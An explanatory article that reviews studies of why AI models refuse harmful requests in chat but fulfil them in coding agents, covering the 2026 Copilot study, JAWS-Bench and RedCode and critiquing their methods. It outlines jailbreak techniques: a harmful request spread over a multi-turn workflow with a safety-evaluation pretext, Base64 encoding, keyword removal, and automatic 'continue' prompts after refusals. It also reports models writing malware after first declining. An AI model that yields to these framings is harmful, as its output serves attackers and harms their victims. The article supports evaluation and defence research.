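# Why AI models refuse harmful requests in chat but may fulfil them in coding agents

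## Chat assistants, coding agents and refusals

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies offer the same models in several forms. In a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, the model answers a person's messages. In a coding agent, it reads and edits files and runs commands over many steps, often inside a code editor or integrated development environment (IDE). Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for working malware. Researchers have mostly tested that training by sending harmful requests in chat and counting the refusals.

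Those counts may be weak evidence of how coding agents behave. Kumar and Maple found in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) that models that fulfilled 8 of 816 harmful requests in chat fulfilled all 816 during a longer coding session. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The refusal gap is the model's refusal rate in chat minus its refusal rate on the same requests in a coding or tool-using setting.

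### One request in three settings

Suppose a programmer wants a function that tells whether a year is a leap year.

If she asks in a chat window, the model receives a system prompt, which is a block of instructions from the company that runs the product, followed by any earlier messages and then her request. A chat window inside a code editor adds more context. According to the *Application card* for Copilot Chat, a product of the code-hosting company GitHub, the software combines the user's prompt with context such as open files, the current repository and the chat history. The model replies with a message containing a few lines of code and perhaps a remark that 1900 was not a leap year. Her project doesn't change until she copies the code into it.

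She can also use inline completion by starting to type the function in a file and pausing. The software sends the model the code around her cursor and snippets from other open tabs, and the model proposes the next lines, which she accepts or ignores. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions describes a model that may output only code edits, with no free-form reply. GitHub's system prompt still requires the model to refuse requests that may breach the company's policies, though a refusal is an odd response when nobody has asked a question.

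Or she can tell a coding agent to add the function to her project and get the tests to pass. A harness now sits between her and the model. This is the software that supplies the system prompt, the tools, the files and the loop (some papers call it a scaffold). GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the harness in the editor VS Code collects relevant files from the open project, adds information about the user and the definitions of all available tools, and sends everything to the model. The model's first output is probably a tool call, which is structured output that makes the harness do something, such as search the project for existing date functions. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model next issues an edit to a file, then a command to run the tests. The test for 1900 fails, the harness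 sends back the error message, and the model issues a correction. The model writes to the programmer only at the end, in a short message saying that the work is done.

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, put this loop into symbols. Let $W$ be the workspace, the files and folders that the agent can read and change. At step $l$ the agent picks a tool $g_l$ and arguments $x_l$. The tool returns an observation $o_l$, and the workspace passes to its next state:

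$$o_l = g_l(x_l; W_l), \qquad W_{l+1} = \Phi(W_l, o_l)$$

Reading a file leaves $W$ unchanged, while writing a file or running a command can change it. In plain chat, the model produces only a reply. A coding agent produces the final state of $W$ and whatever effects its commands had along the way, and its reply does little more than describe that work. An artefact is anything the agent produces other than its reply, such as a file, a script or test data.

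VS Code labels each message as coming from the system, the user or a tool, but GitHub notes that the backend then combines them into a single text prompt. A harmful request typed in chat and the same request in a data file therefore both reach the model as parts of one text, and any difference in how the model treats them is learned.

### How a model learns to refuse, and what else can block a request

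In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it to follow some instructions and decline others. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists three common methods for safety training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses such comparisons without a separate scoring model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) takes the judgments from an AI model instead of from people. Developers include harmful requests among the training examples, many of them from red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and reward refusals over helpful answers. The model learns a tendency to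 refuse, but how far this extends beyond the training examples has to be tested.

The model's own training is only one of three layers that can block a request. Another is the harness's instructions to the model, given in the system prompt. Microsoft publishes sample wording for such instructions in *Safety system message templates*, including the line "You must not generate content that may be harmful to someone physically or emotionally". Mazeika and colleagues count system prompts among the model's own defences, which makes sense when the model's developer writes them. For coding agents it is better to treat training and the system prompt separately, because one model runs under different system prompts in different products, and a harness maker can rewrite the prompt without retraining the model.

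The remaining layer consists of filters run by the product, which are separate programs that inspect text entering or leaving the model. Microsoft's consumer Copilot passes the prompt, the conversation history and the system message through several input classifiers. For GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* describes checks before the model receives the prompt and a toxicity filter on the model's output. Coverage varies between products, and GitHub writes that filters screen the prompts and responses of Copilot Chat "when enabled".

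GitHub's *Application card* mostly lists other kinds of safeguards for its cloud and command-line agents: limited permissions, a firewall, scans for security vulnerabilities, and prompts that ask the user to approve a file change or a command. These protect the project and its owner, but they do much less to stop a user who wants something harmful, because that same user approves each step.

So when a product declines a request in chat, an outside observer usually cannot tell which layer did the work.

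### What counts as harmful output

Studies of coding agents often report "harmful output" as if it were one thing. It covers at least three.

- **Harmful text stored in code.** The agent writes an answer it would refuse to give in chat, but as a comment, a string or a row of test data. The program around it may be innocuous. Kumar and Maple studied output of this type.
- **Malicious code.** The program itself does damage when someone runs it, as spyware or ransomware does. Saha and colleagues tested for this.
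- **Harmful actions through tools.** The agent does the harmful thing by calling a tool. In one task from Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, the user asks the agent to find a passport forger and email an order; the tools are simulated, so no email leaves the machine.

Harmful text, malicious code and harmful actions have to be judged differently. Harmful text causes harm when someone reads it, so a judge can score it like a chat answer, as long as the judge opens the file. Malicious code may look dangerous but fail to run. A harmful action is complete once the harness executes the tool call, whatever the model writes afterwards.

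Three sets of test requests recur in this literature. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, which has 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. AgentHarm has 110 malicious tasks (440 with variants), each requiring several tool calls.

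Whichever set a study uses, it must decide what to count. The refusal rate is easy to measure, and it is tempting to treat everything else as a success for the attacker. Mazeika and colleagues instead define an attack success rate. For $N$ test cases $x_i$ aimed at a behaviour $y$, with $f(x_i)$ the model's output and $c$ a classifier that returns 1 if the output exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not,

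$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y).$$

The share of harmful requests a model doesn't refuse can be much higher than the share it fulfils. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sent GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, 32 harmful requests in Base64, an encoding that represents data as ordinary text characters. The model refused 6% of them and gave on-topic responses to 3%. The other 91% of responses were unclear because the model could not make sense of the encoding. Counting every non-refusal as a success would put the attack's success rate at 94%.

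The same mistake is easy to make with coding agents. An agent can accept a malicious request and produce a harmless teaching template, so Saha and colleagues check in sequence whether the agent complied, whether its output is harmful, whether the code parses and whether it runs to the end. Kumar and Maple count an output only if it is specific, actionable and does what the request asked, which excludes partial answers and bare warnings. They contrast this with Hammurabi's Code, a benchmark of harmful programming requests whose creators scored every non-refusal as harmful.

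Evaluations can also record a harmful run as safe. Andriushchenko and colleagues had to search all of an agent's messages for refusals, because agents sometimes refused after they had already run several tools. Scoring such a run as "refused" would miss the harm already done.

### Two hypotheses about why refusals fail

The best-known account of why safety training fails predates today's coding agents. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes after studying jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

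They named one competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. The authors traced the conflict to the training objective itself. In InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 built on, the objective has roughly this form:

*reward for preferred responses − β × distance from the earlier model + λ × fit to the pretraining text*

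The last two terms hold the model close to what it was before, so safety always involves a trade-off. In a test of this, GPT-4 received 32 harmful prompts with added instructions that ruled out the usual phrasing of a refusal. It gave on-topic answers to 25% of them, compared with 3% without the instructions. Instructions that encouraged refusal wording instead reduced the figure to zero, so the extra text alone does not explain the increase.

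The other proposed cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so a model gains abilities that its refusal examples don't cover. The clearest case was harmful prompts encoded in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted them only because it could not read Base64, while GPT-4 could read it and answered 34% of them. Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The paper also lists unusual output formats among the neglected areas, such as JSON, a structured text format that harnesses commonly use for tool calls.

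Both remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data or weights of these commercial models, and they described their confirmation as indirect. If an attack designed on a principle works, that is some evidence for the principle, but the attack might work for other reasons. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair "a prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for failure were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model withstands individually. Its reasoning was that safety training overfits to the patterns it has covered.

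Wei and colleagues made no predictions about coding agents, so these have to be derived.

If competing objectives explain the refusal gap, the pressure to finish a task should matter most. The model should refuse when a harmful request only appears in a file or asks for a single edit, but comply when refusing would leave a test failing or a task unfinished. It should often still recognize that the request is harmful, and might include a warning or a written refusal alongside the forbidden output. An instruction that ranks safety above completing the task should restore many refusals. More training data of the same kind should not help much, because the conflict comes from what training rewards.

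If mismatched generalisation explains the gap between chat assistants and coding agents, the form of the exchange should matter most. Safety training examples plausibly consist largely of conversations, though outsiders can rarely check this. If they do, moving a request from a conversation into a tool call or a data file should weaken refusals even without task pressure, and any internal sign that the model has detected harm should be fainter. Adding refusal examples in the format of coding agents should close much of the gap. Without them, the gap could widen as models get better at handling new formats.

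A coding agent usually brings both an unfamiliar format and a task to finish, so a difference between chat and agent fits either hypothesis, or the two together. Experiments can separate the two explanations by varying the pressure to finish the task while holding the format fixed, or the reverse. The experiments also need to hold the product's own layers constant, because a filter that reads chat replies but skips files would produce a gap in harmful output even if the model behaved identically in both places.

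## The 2026 study of GitHub Copilot

Kumar and Maple, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, released their study in July 2026. In a paired test, they gave each harmful request to the same model in several settings, so any difference in the answers should come from the setting. The main question about their result is how much of the difference does.

The researchers tested four models in GitHub Copilot Chat inside Visual Studio Code (VS Code): Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google. They took 204 requests from HarmBench, AdvBench and Hammurabi's Code. The Next Web's *Researchers broke GitHub Copilot’s safety by hiding harm in a workflow* gives two examples: how to fool a breathalyser and how to smuggle bulk cash out of the United States.

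Every model received every request under four conditions. In direct chat, Kumar and Maple typed the request unchanged into the chat panel. In the file condition, they asked the model to read the request from a data file and answer it. In the code-edit condition, they asked the model to add the harmful request and an answer to it to some code in a single step. In the full workflow, they spread the request over ordinary engineering steps in a longer session. The human operator supplied the requests, but the model wrote all the harmful text in the answers itself, into the project's files.

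The first three conditions were baselines. In each, the four models together gave 8 harmful answers to 816 requests (204 per model). In the full workflow, they gave 816 harmful answers.

| Model | Hammurabi's Code, each baseline | HarmBench and AdvBench, each baseline | All requests, full workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 78 | 0 of 126 | 204 of 204 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 78 | 0 of 126 | 204 of 204 |
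| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 of 78 | 0 of 126 | 204 of 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 78 | 0 of 126 | 204 of 204 |
| Total | 8 of 312 | 0 of 504 | 816 of 816 |

The attack success rate rose from 1% to 100%, a refusal gap of about 99 percentage points. The baselines match exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, answered four requests in chat, four from the file and four as code edits. The same few requests probably got through each time because the models didn't treat them as harmful in any form.

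### How the raters judged the answers

Kumar and Maple's rubric was strict, although a 100% success rate might suggest lenient scoring. Answers had to be specific and actionable to count as successes, and safe alternatives and general educational discussion counted as failures.

The researchers first checked the workflow answers themselves and judged all 816 harmful. Two expert raters then scored the answers independently. They saw the models only as Model A to Model D, so that their opinions of Anthropic or Google could not affect the scores. Both raters marked all 816 as successful.

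This perfect agreement is less informative than it looks. Researchers usually correct agreement for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement they observe and $p_e$ is the agreement they would expect if each rater assigned labels at random, at that rater's usual rates. When both raters say yes to everything, $p_o$ and $p_e$ both equal 1 and kappa is zero divided by zero. Kumar and Maple therefore leave it out, correctly. But there is a practical problem behind the undefined fraction. Two careful raters and two raters who approved everything without reading would have produced the same scores. The pile they received held only workflow answers, so they had no clear failures to catch. A few vague or partial answers mixed in would have shown whether they could tell the difference.

 

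Even so, lenient grading probably doesn't explain much of the result, because most baseline responses were outright refusals, which are hard to mistake for usable answers. The rubric doesn't include running the code, so whether a response to a programming request is "actionable" is a reader's judgment. It also doesn't measure whether an answer adds anything to what a web search would find.

### What the file and code-edit baselines rule out

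Two extra baselines tested a simple explanation for the result, that safety training covers only conversation and a model therefore stops refusing as soon as files are involved. In the file baseline, the request came from a file but the answer still went into the chat. In the code-edit baseline, the model wrote its answer as a code edit. Neither change affected the number of harmful answers.

In the code-edit condition, models sometimes refused by writing that they could not modify the code to generate harmful responses. In these cases, they treated the edit as equivalent to answering the request.

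Those refusals are also evidence against an explanation based on the product's filters. If Copilot Chat's content filter did all the refusing in chat and never looked inside files, the code-edit baseline should have let a good deal of harmful text through, and it didn't. Filters may still have played a part. Kumar and Maple acknowledge that they could not control hidden system prompts, safety filters or updates to the hosted models, and a filter could have caught a harmful request in a short exchange but missed it in a long one.

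The baselines fit Wei and colleagues' competing objectives hypothesis better than their mismatched generalisation hypothesis. The models refused when a request was simply placed in a file or asked for one edit, but complied when it came in the middle of a larger job. If mismatched generalisation in its simplest form were the cause, refusals would have weakened as soon as the format changed. A modified version is still possible, because the models' safety training may have covered files and single edits but not long sessions full of code and tool output. The baselines are too short to test that.

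### Whether the workflow is the cause

Kumar and Maple conclude that the multi-turn workflow in the editor causes the failure, and that neither the prompts alone nor a simple file or code framing does. The baselines support ruling out the prompts and the simple framing. Showing that the multi-turn workflow is the cause requires more evidence, because the full workflow differs from the code-edit baseline in several ways at once.

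Each baseline was a single request, whereas the scripted session took about six exchanges to produce the first harmful answers. Kumar and Maple did not test an equally long conversation outside the editor, though the earlier work they cite includes multi-turn jailbreaks of ordinary chatbots. If six turns of plain conversation would have overcome the refusals just as well, the harmful answers were due to the length of the session rather than the coding.

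The session also presented the task as safety evaluation, which does require examples of harmful requests and answers, so the text appeared to have a legitimate use. The model may have complied because of this false justification, which could also happen in chat, or because something about agentic work suppressed its refusal. Testing a single chat message that stated the same purpose would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

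Kumar and Maple used one script throughout and fixed the operator's turns in advance, including the feedback on the agent's progress, which did not depend on any real result. This meant that the operator could not push harder when a particular model resisted. But because no part of the script varied, it is unclear which parts led the models to comply. The 100% success rate applies to this script and is not an estimate of how often coding agents produce harmful text. Fewer than six exchanges might also be enough, because Kumar and Maple did not search for a shorter version.

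The last difficulty concerns how many observations there really are. With no refusals in 816 attempts, it is natural to ask how high the true refusal rate could be. If each attempt were an independent trial with refusal probability $p$, the chance of seeing no refusals in $n$ attempts would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

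$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three (the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$). For 816 attempts, it gives a misleadingly tight bound of 3/816, or about 0.4%.

But the attempts were not independent. Kumar and Maple usually had the agent write its answers in successive small batches. After the first batch, the session already contained harmful answers that the model itself had written, and a model that has just complied with several such requests is presumably more likely to comply with the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each batch held ten requests and that the model accepted or refused each batch as a whole. The 816 answers would then amount to about 82 trials, and the bound would be 3.7%. Or suppose that each model in effect made one decision, at the first batch, and stuck to it. There would then be only four trials, which is too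 few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives a bound of 53%. We can't tell from the counts alone which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

Even a correct bound would cover only sampling error. It would apply only to this script and to these models as the companies served them during the experiment.

The main contrast still holds. Four models from two companies refused nearly every request in the baselines and none in the full workflow, although the requests and the editor were the same. Something about the longer session leads the models to fulfil requests that they mostly refuse when these come in a file or as a single edit. It is still unclear whether the cause is the engineering work, the length, the stated purpose or some combination.

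### Hammurabi's Code and the eight baseline answers

The eight harmful answers in each baseline were produced without a workflow, and all responded to requests from the Hammurabi's Code benchmark. Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Code Red!* because they suspected that existing safety training might not carry over to software engineering. They wrote 509 prompts by hand and sorted them into 26 subcategories under three headings: copyright (165 prompts), malware (155) and unfair or dangerous uses (189). They tried to leave out dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

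They tested the prompts on 70 models through an online service that gives programs access to many models. The models had no workspace or tools, so although the requests concern code, the setting is much closer to chat than to a coding agent. The models date from before 2025, and a price limit excluded the most expensive ones. The results are now out of date and are useful mainly for what they show about the requests.

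Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave each response one of four labels: a refusal, a refusal with harmless information, an answer with a warning, or a direct answer. These labels are more detailed than the all-or-nothing scoring that Kumar and Maple attribute to the benchmark. Three of the researchers labelled 1,000 responses and agreed almost perfectly. They then trained a classifier on those labels to score the rest. It agreed with the human labels somewhat less closely than the researchers had agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.82.

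The responses depended heavily on the topic. On copyright, models rarely refused outright, and nearly half of their responses offered harmless information. On malware, most responses were refusals or answers with a warning. Watermarking, remote access tools and attacks on machine-learning models each drew direct answers close to half the time. The researchers point out that remote access tools have many legitimate uses, such as technical support, and suggest that the illicit purpose stated in the prompts may not have been enough to trigger a refusal.

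Specialised coding models did not stand out. In a ranking of all 70 models from fewest direct harmful answers to most, the three coding models came 20th, 49th and 62nd. Larger models gave somewhat fewer harmful answers, but the correlation with size was only −0.27, so size accounts for about 7% of the variation between models. The makers of several of the worst performers had deliberately removed refusals from the training data.

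Al-Kaswan and colleagues also had trouble telling a model's refusals from a filter's. Some responses from a Google coding model broke off and ended in a stock apology, and some requests to OpenAI's models returned an error with a message that the request had been flagged. The researchers attributed both behaviours to separate systems around the models and scored the whole service, counting a blocked response as harmless. Kumar and Maple likewise tested a whole product.

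In each baseline, the four models answered 8 of 312 requests from Hammurabi's Code (2.6%) and none of the 504 from the other two benchmarks. The eight may well have a plausible legitimate use, in which case a model could answer them without its refusal training having failed in the usual sense.

The zeros may also be partly due to Copilot being a programming assistant. GitHub's bug-bounty rules class chats unrelated to programming as off topic, and a model running under a coding product's system prompt might refuse a question about breathalysers partly because it isn't about code. If so, the baselines overstate how firmly the models refuse requests because they are harmful, and the full workflow succeeded partly by making the requests look relevant to the coding task. Asking Copilot harmless questions unrelated to programming in the same chat panel would show how much this matters.

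### Replies, replications and bug bounties

Kumar and Maple told the affected companies about their findings and withheld the harmful outputs and exact prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Your coding agent says no in chat and yes in the code* (9 July 2026). The Next Web mentions requests for comment to Anthropic, Google and GitHub, but neither outlet includes a reply from a vendor. No public response from these companies or Microsoft is known. This is weak evidence about what they did privately, since a company can change a hosted product without announcing it.

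No replication on another editor is known either. Kumar and Maple name Cursor, Cline and Windsurf as candidates, because running the same models in other harnesses would help show whether the weakness lies in the model, the harness or the combination. The Next Web asserts that nothing about the method is specific to Copilot, which is plausible but so far unconfirmed. Withholding the prompts was sensible, but it also makes exact replication harder.

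The vendors' bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, offer little incentive to do this work. They mostly reward findings that cross a security boundary, for example by exposing one customer's data to another. In the Copilot study, the person who asks for the harmful text also receives it, in a workspace they control, so no one's security has been breached on the usual definition.

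GitHub's programme does not accept reports about Copilot Chat in VS Code. Microsoft owns and maintains that extension, so GitHub refers researchers to Microsoft. The programme covers GitHub's command-line agent and its cloud coding agent, but a report on the cloud agent has to show a result such as access to another repository or a change that skips a required review. When a user accepts a change that Copilot proposes, GitHub treats the outcome as the user's decision.

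Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists the consumer versions of Copilot in the browser, in Windows and in messaging apps, but not Copilot in VS Code. It pays between $250 and $30,000 for security flaws, and typically nothing for issues that concern only the content of an answer. Researchers can still report those issues to Microsoft under the label "AI derived harm". Google's AI reward programme, announced in October 2025, similarly excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google encourages researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

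Microsoft also publishes a scheme for classifying such reports. It rates security flaws by severity but sorts content-related issues only into those Microsoft will investigate and those it won't. The category closest to the Copilot study is "Malicious Uses", which covers output that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to do harm, particularly when the information is not widely available. Kumar and Maple's rubric has no such condition. Their raters would count a clear, usable guide to fooling a breathalyser as a success, but Microsoft could reasonably decide not to investigate it.

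## Malicious code already in the project: the JAWS-Bench experiments

In the Copilot study, the model wrote the harmful answers into an ordinary engineering project. Saha and colleagues instead tested agents in workspaces that already contained malicious code, where the user asks the agent to supply the missing piece. They released their benchmark, JAWS-Bench ("Jailbreaks Across WorkSpaces"), in October 2025 and later revised the paper.

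### Three workspaces and four measures

JAWS-Bench has three kinds of workspace, meant to match attackers of increasing programming skill.

- **Empty (JAWS-0).** The agent receives a written request for a malicious program and a folder with nothing in it. The 182 requests come from *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models without an agent.
- **Single file (JAWS-1).** The folder holds one malicious file with a gap, and the agent has to fill it. The 100 tasks also come from RMCBench, whose creators built them from malicious code on GitHub.
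- **Multi-file (JAWS-M).** The folder holds a malicious project whose modules import one another, and one function has no body. An uncensored language model wrote about 180 of these projects for the researchers.

The agent ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness, with no human involved. Saha and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4.1 and o1 from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Mistral Large 2.1, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3 8B. These models came out between April 2024 and April 2025, so they are now well behind the frontier.

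The four checks (complied $C$, harmful $H$, parses $P$, runs without an error $R$) give cumulative shares of the set of requests $S$:

$$\frac{|C|}{|S|}, \qquad \frac{|C \cap H|}{|S|}, \qquad \frac{|C \cap H \cap P|}{|S|}, \qquad \frac{|C \cap H \cap P \cap R|}{|S|}.$$

The second of these is the attack success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, judged compliance and harm. A small agent checked the rest by parsing and running the files. The researchers reviewed 50 of that agent's verdicts on whether code ran and agreed with all of them.

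| Workspace | Complied | Harmful | Parses | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 61% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
| Single file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Multi-file | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

The top row averages seven models and the other two average six, because Llama 3 8B has results only for the empty workspace. Without Llama 3 8B, the top row is 54% harmful and 28% running, so the pattern holds when all three rows cover the same six models.

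Showing that code runs doesn't show that it works as malware. A script that prints a message and exits would pass the test, while spyware that runs until somebody stops it might fail.

### Why so few single-file programs ran

Agents complied more often in the single-file workspace than in the empty one, but only 4% of the single-file tasks ended in a harmful program that ran. Most of the drop came after the agents had complied, between the harm check (71%) and the parsing check (26%). Greater caution doesn't explain it, since that would have lowered compliance.

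Saha and colleagues attribute the loss to poor integration: imports that don't resolve, missing entry points, and partial edits that leave the code inconsistent. Edits that failed outright account for only part of the loss, since about 11% of the single-file runs ended with one.

Much of the rest may have little to do with the agent. Chen and colleagues report cutting an average of 3.8 lines from each file, and never more than 17, so nearly all of the finished program is code that a stranger put on GitHub, in any of nine programming languages. If that code needs a particular operating system or an old version of a library, it will fail in the test container however well the agent fills the gap. A model told to write deployable code generated the multi-file projects, which may be why the figure rises again to 31% for them. Running each program before removing any code would show how many could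 have worked.

The three figures for running code measure different abilities, because the agent writes the whole program in the empty workspace but only a small part of someone else's program in the other two.

### Whether existing code lowers refusals

The compliance column is more informative about refusals, and GPT-4.1 is the clearest case. It complied with 33% of requests in the empty workspace, 98% in the single-file workspace and 97% in the multi-file one. o1 complied with 24%, 60% and 65%, respectively.

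When the workspace held a single file, compliance fell from 77% to 57% for Mistral Large and from 74% to 56% for Llama 3.1 70B. Saha and colleagues attribute these drops to failed edits rather than greater caution. The judge's instructions count an output as a refusal if the gap marker is still in the file, even if the agent tried to make the edit and failed.

Another scoring rule raises the harm figures. In the empty workspace, an output is harmful if it carries out the malicious function in the request. In the other two workspaces, any completion counts as harmful, even if the added lines are innocuous, because the finished file is complete malware. This rule is reasonable if the concern is the finished file, but it means that four lines of routine file handling score the same as an entire computer worm. Part of the rise from 58% to 74% therefore comes from the change in what counts as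 harmful.

Models also seldom refused to complete malicious code when they were not running in an agent. In 2024, Chen and colleagues gave 11 models malicious coding tasks as single prompts, with no tools and no agent loop. The models refused 61% of requests that named the malicious purpose, 28% of requests that described it without such words, and 15% of the code-completion tasks. The tasks differed, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

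This seems to conflict with the Copilot study, where asking for a single code edit didn't weaken refusals at all. The results probably differ because Kumar and Maple openly asked the model to answer a harmful request, while in JAWS-Bench the model has to fill a gap and infer the harm from the surrounding code. The Copilot models were also newer, and their training may have covered more tasks of this kind.

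### RedCode, the earlier finding

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already found that models often do not refuse harmful requests written as code. One part of the benchmark has 160 prompts, each giving the opening line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, with the malicious parts stated explicitly. Most of the nine models refused few of these, although models of that generation usually rejected plain-language requests for malware. The researchers suggest that safety training covered code inputs less well (the mismatched generalisation hypothesis), but add that their prompts were also unusually detailed.

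In another part of RedCode, researchers asked agents to run risky operations in 4,050 test cases. The agents refused less often when the request was in plain language than when it was in code, which looks like the opposite result. The details visible to the model may explain both results. For example, a loose description of deleting a system file can leave out the file's name, which the code has to include. Agents refused most often when the operations involved the operating system and file system, and GPT-4 also refused fairly often when a web address contained a word such as "malicious".

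Refusal also depends on the kind of output requested. Young and Moody (2026) report in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* that, in their own unpublished test, 13 specialised coding models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful but fewer of the matching requests to program it. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models.

### Requests without malicious keywords

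In JAWS-Bench's empty workspace, 80 requests contain an explicit malicious keyword and 102 don't, so comparing the two groups can help show whether models respond to surface cues. GPT-4.1 produced harmful output for 15% of the requests with a keyword and 49% of those without one. The averages across all seven models were 45% and 71%.

Saha and colleagues conclude that removing keywords is enough to get around the models' safeguards. RedCode offers some support for this conclusion. When Guo and colleagues put a persuasive sentence before risky code, some agents refused more often, apparently because the sentence looked like a jailbreak.

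However, the keyword-free requests are not rewordings of the explicit ones and may simply be milder overall. Chen and colleagues wrote 182 requests and then sorted them by whether they contained any of 83 keywords.

Removing the keyword can also remove the evidence of harm. A request for a program that opens thousands of connections to a server could come from an attacker, or from an engineer testing how much traffic her own site can handle. The judge's instructions describe the requested function as malicious, so the judge would score a load-testing tool as a successful attack. Some of GPT-4.1's extra compliance may therefore be a sensible response to a dual-use request. To isolate the effect of the keywords, researchers would need to write each request with and without them, and check that people still recognise the harm in the version without them.

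The figures for o1 also need correcting. The paper gives o1's success rate on keyword-free requests as 65% in one place and 26% in another. Only 26% is consistent with o1's overall average, and using it makes o1's increase about 1.4-fold, not the 3.45-fold the paper highlights.

### Bare models compared with agents

Saha and colleagues also sent the explicit requests straight to the models, without OpenHands. They report that adding the agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average.

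| Model | Bare model | Agent | Ratio | Two independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 15.0% | 0.44 | 57% |
| o1 | 10.0% | 18.8% | 1.88 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 63.8% | 1.47 | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.3% | 26.3% | 2.33 | 21% |
| Mistral Large | 32.4% | 57.5% | 1.78 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.8% | 60.0% | 1.12 | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 72.5% | 2.07 | 58% |

(The last column is a calculation explained below, and not a result from the paper.)

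The 1.6 is the mean of the seven ratios. It includes GPT-4.1, where, contrary to the overall increase, the agent produced less than half as much harmful output as the bare model. Without GPT-4.1, the mean is 1.77.

Averaging ratios gives a lot of weight to models that start from a low rate. For o1, the ratio of 1.88 reflects an increase from 8 to 15 harmful outputs out of 80. Dividing the average agent rate (44.8%) by the average bare rate (31.4%) gives 1.43, or 1.61 without GPT-4.1. Leaving out GPT-4.1 helps show what the other six models have in common, but it doesn't give a better estimate of the general effect, because there was no reason to exclude that model beforehand and it was among the newest in the set.

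With 80 requests, every percentage should be a multiple of 1.25. The bare rates for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large aren't, so they are probably based on a different number of responses than the agent rates. This might partly explain GPT-4.1's odd result.

RedCode's comparison shows a change in the same direction as the other six models. When Guo and colleagues put nine models in an agent, the refusal rate fell for all of them, from 43% to 30% on average. GPT-3.5 accounts for half of the total fall, since its rate dropped from 87.5% to 30.6%, while the rate for Claude Opus, the 2024 model, fell only from 98.9% to 96.9%. But RedCode's agent could see the judge's score and revise its answer, and the judge gave refusals the lowest score, zero, so a model that refused was in effect told that it had failed and invited to try again.

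### How much of the effect belongs to the harness

The OpenHands harness similarly sent an automatic message when the model refused, because no human was present to reply. The message instructed the model to continue with whatever approach seemed suitable and never to ask for a human response.

In one logged run, GPT-4.1 declined a user's request for a program to flood a server with traffic. After the automatic message, the model still described real attack code as unethical in its next reasoning step and proposed educational material about such attacks. It then created a file it called an educational simulation, which the researchers classed as a jailbreak. They report that agents expand partial snippets like this into full programs in later steps. The example shows that a refusal can be reversed, but it can't explain the average because it comes from the one model whose success rate was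 lower as an agent.

A refusal usually ends an exchange with a bare model, whereas the agent got at least one more chance. Suppose a model produces harmful output with probability $p$ on each try, and a second try is independent of the first. The chance that at least one try succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^2.$$

The last column of the table applies this to the bare rates. For o1, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, the result is within about five percentage points of the agent's actual rate. The column overstates what a simple retry would achieve, because a model that firmly refuses once will probably refuse again. Still, a second chance could account for a good part of the increase without any contribution from tools or files. Sending the same automatic message to the bare models would have tested this, as would ending the agent's run at its first refusal.

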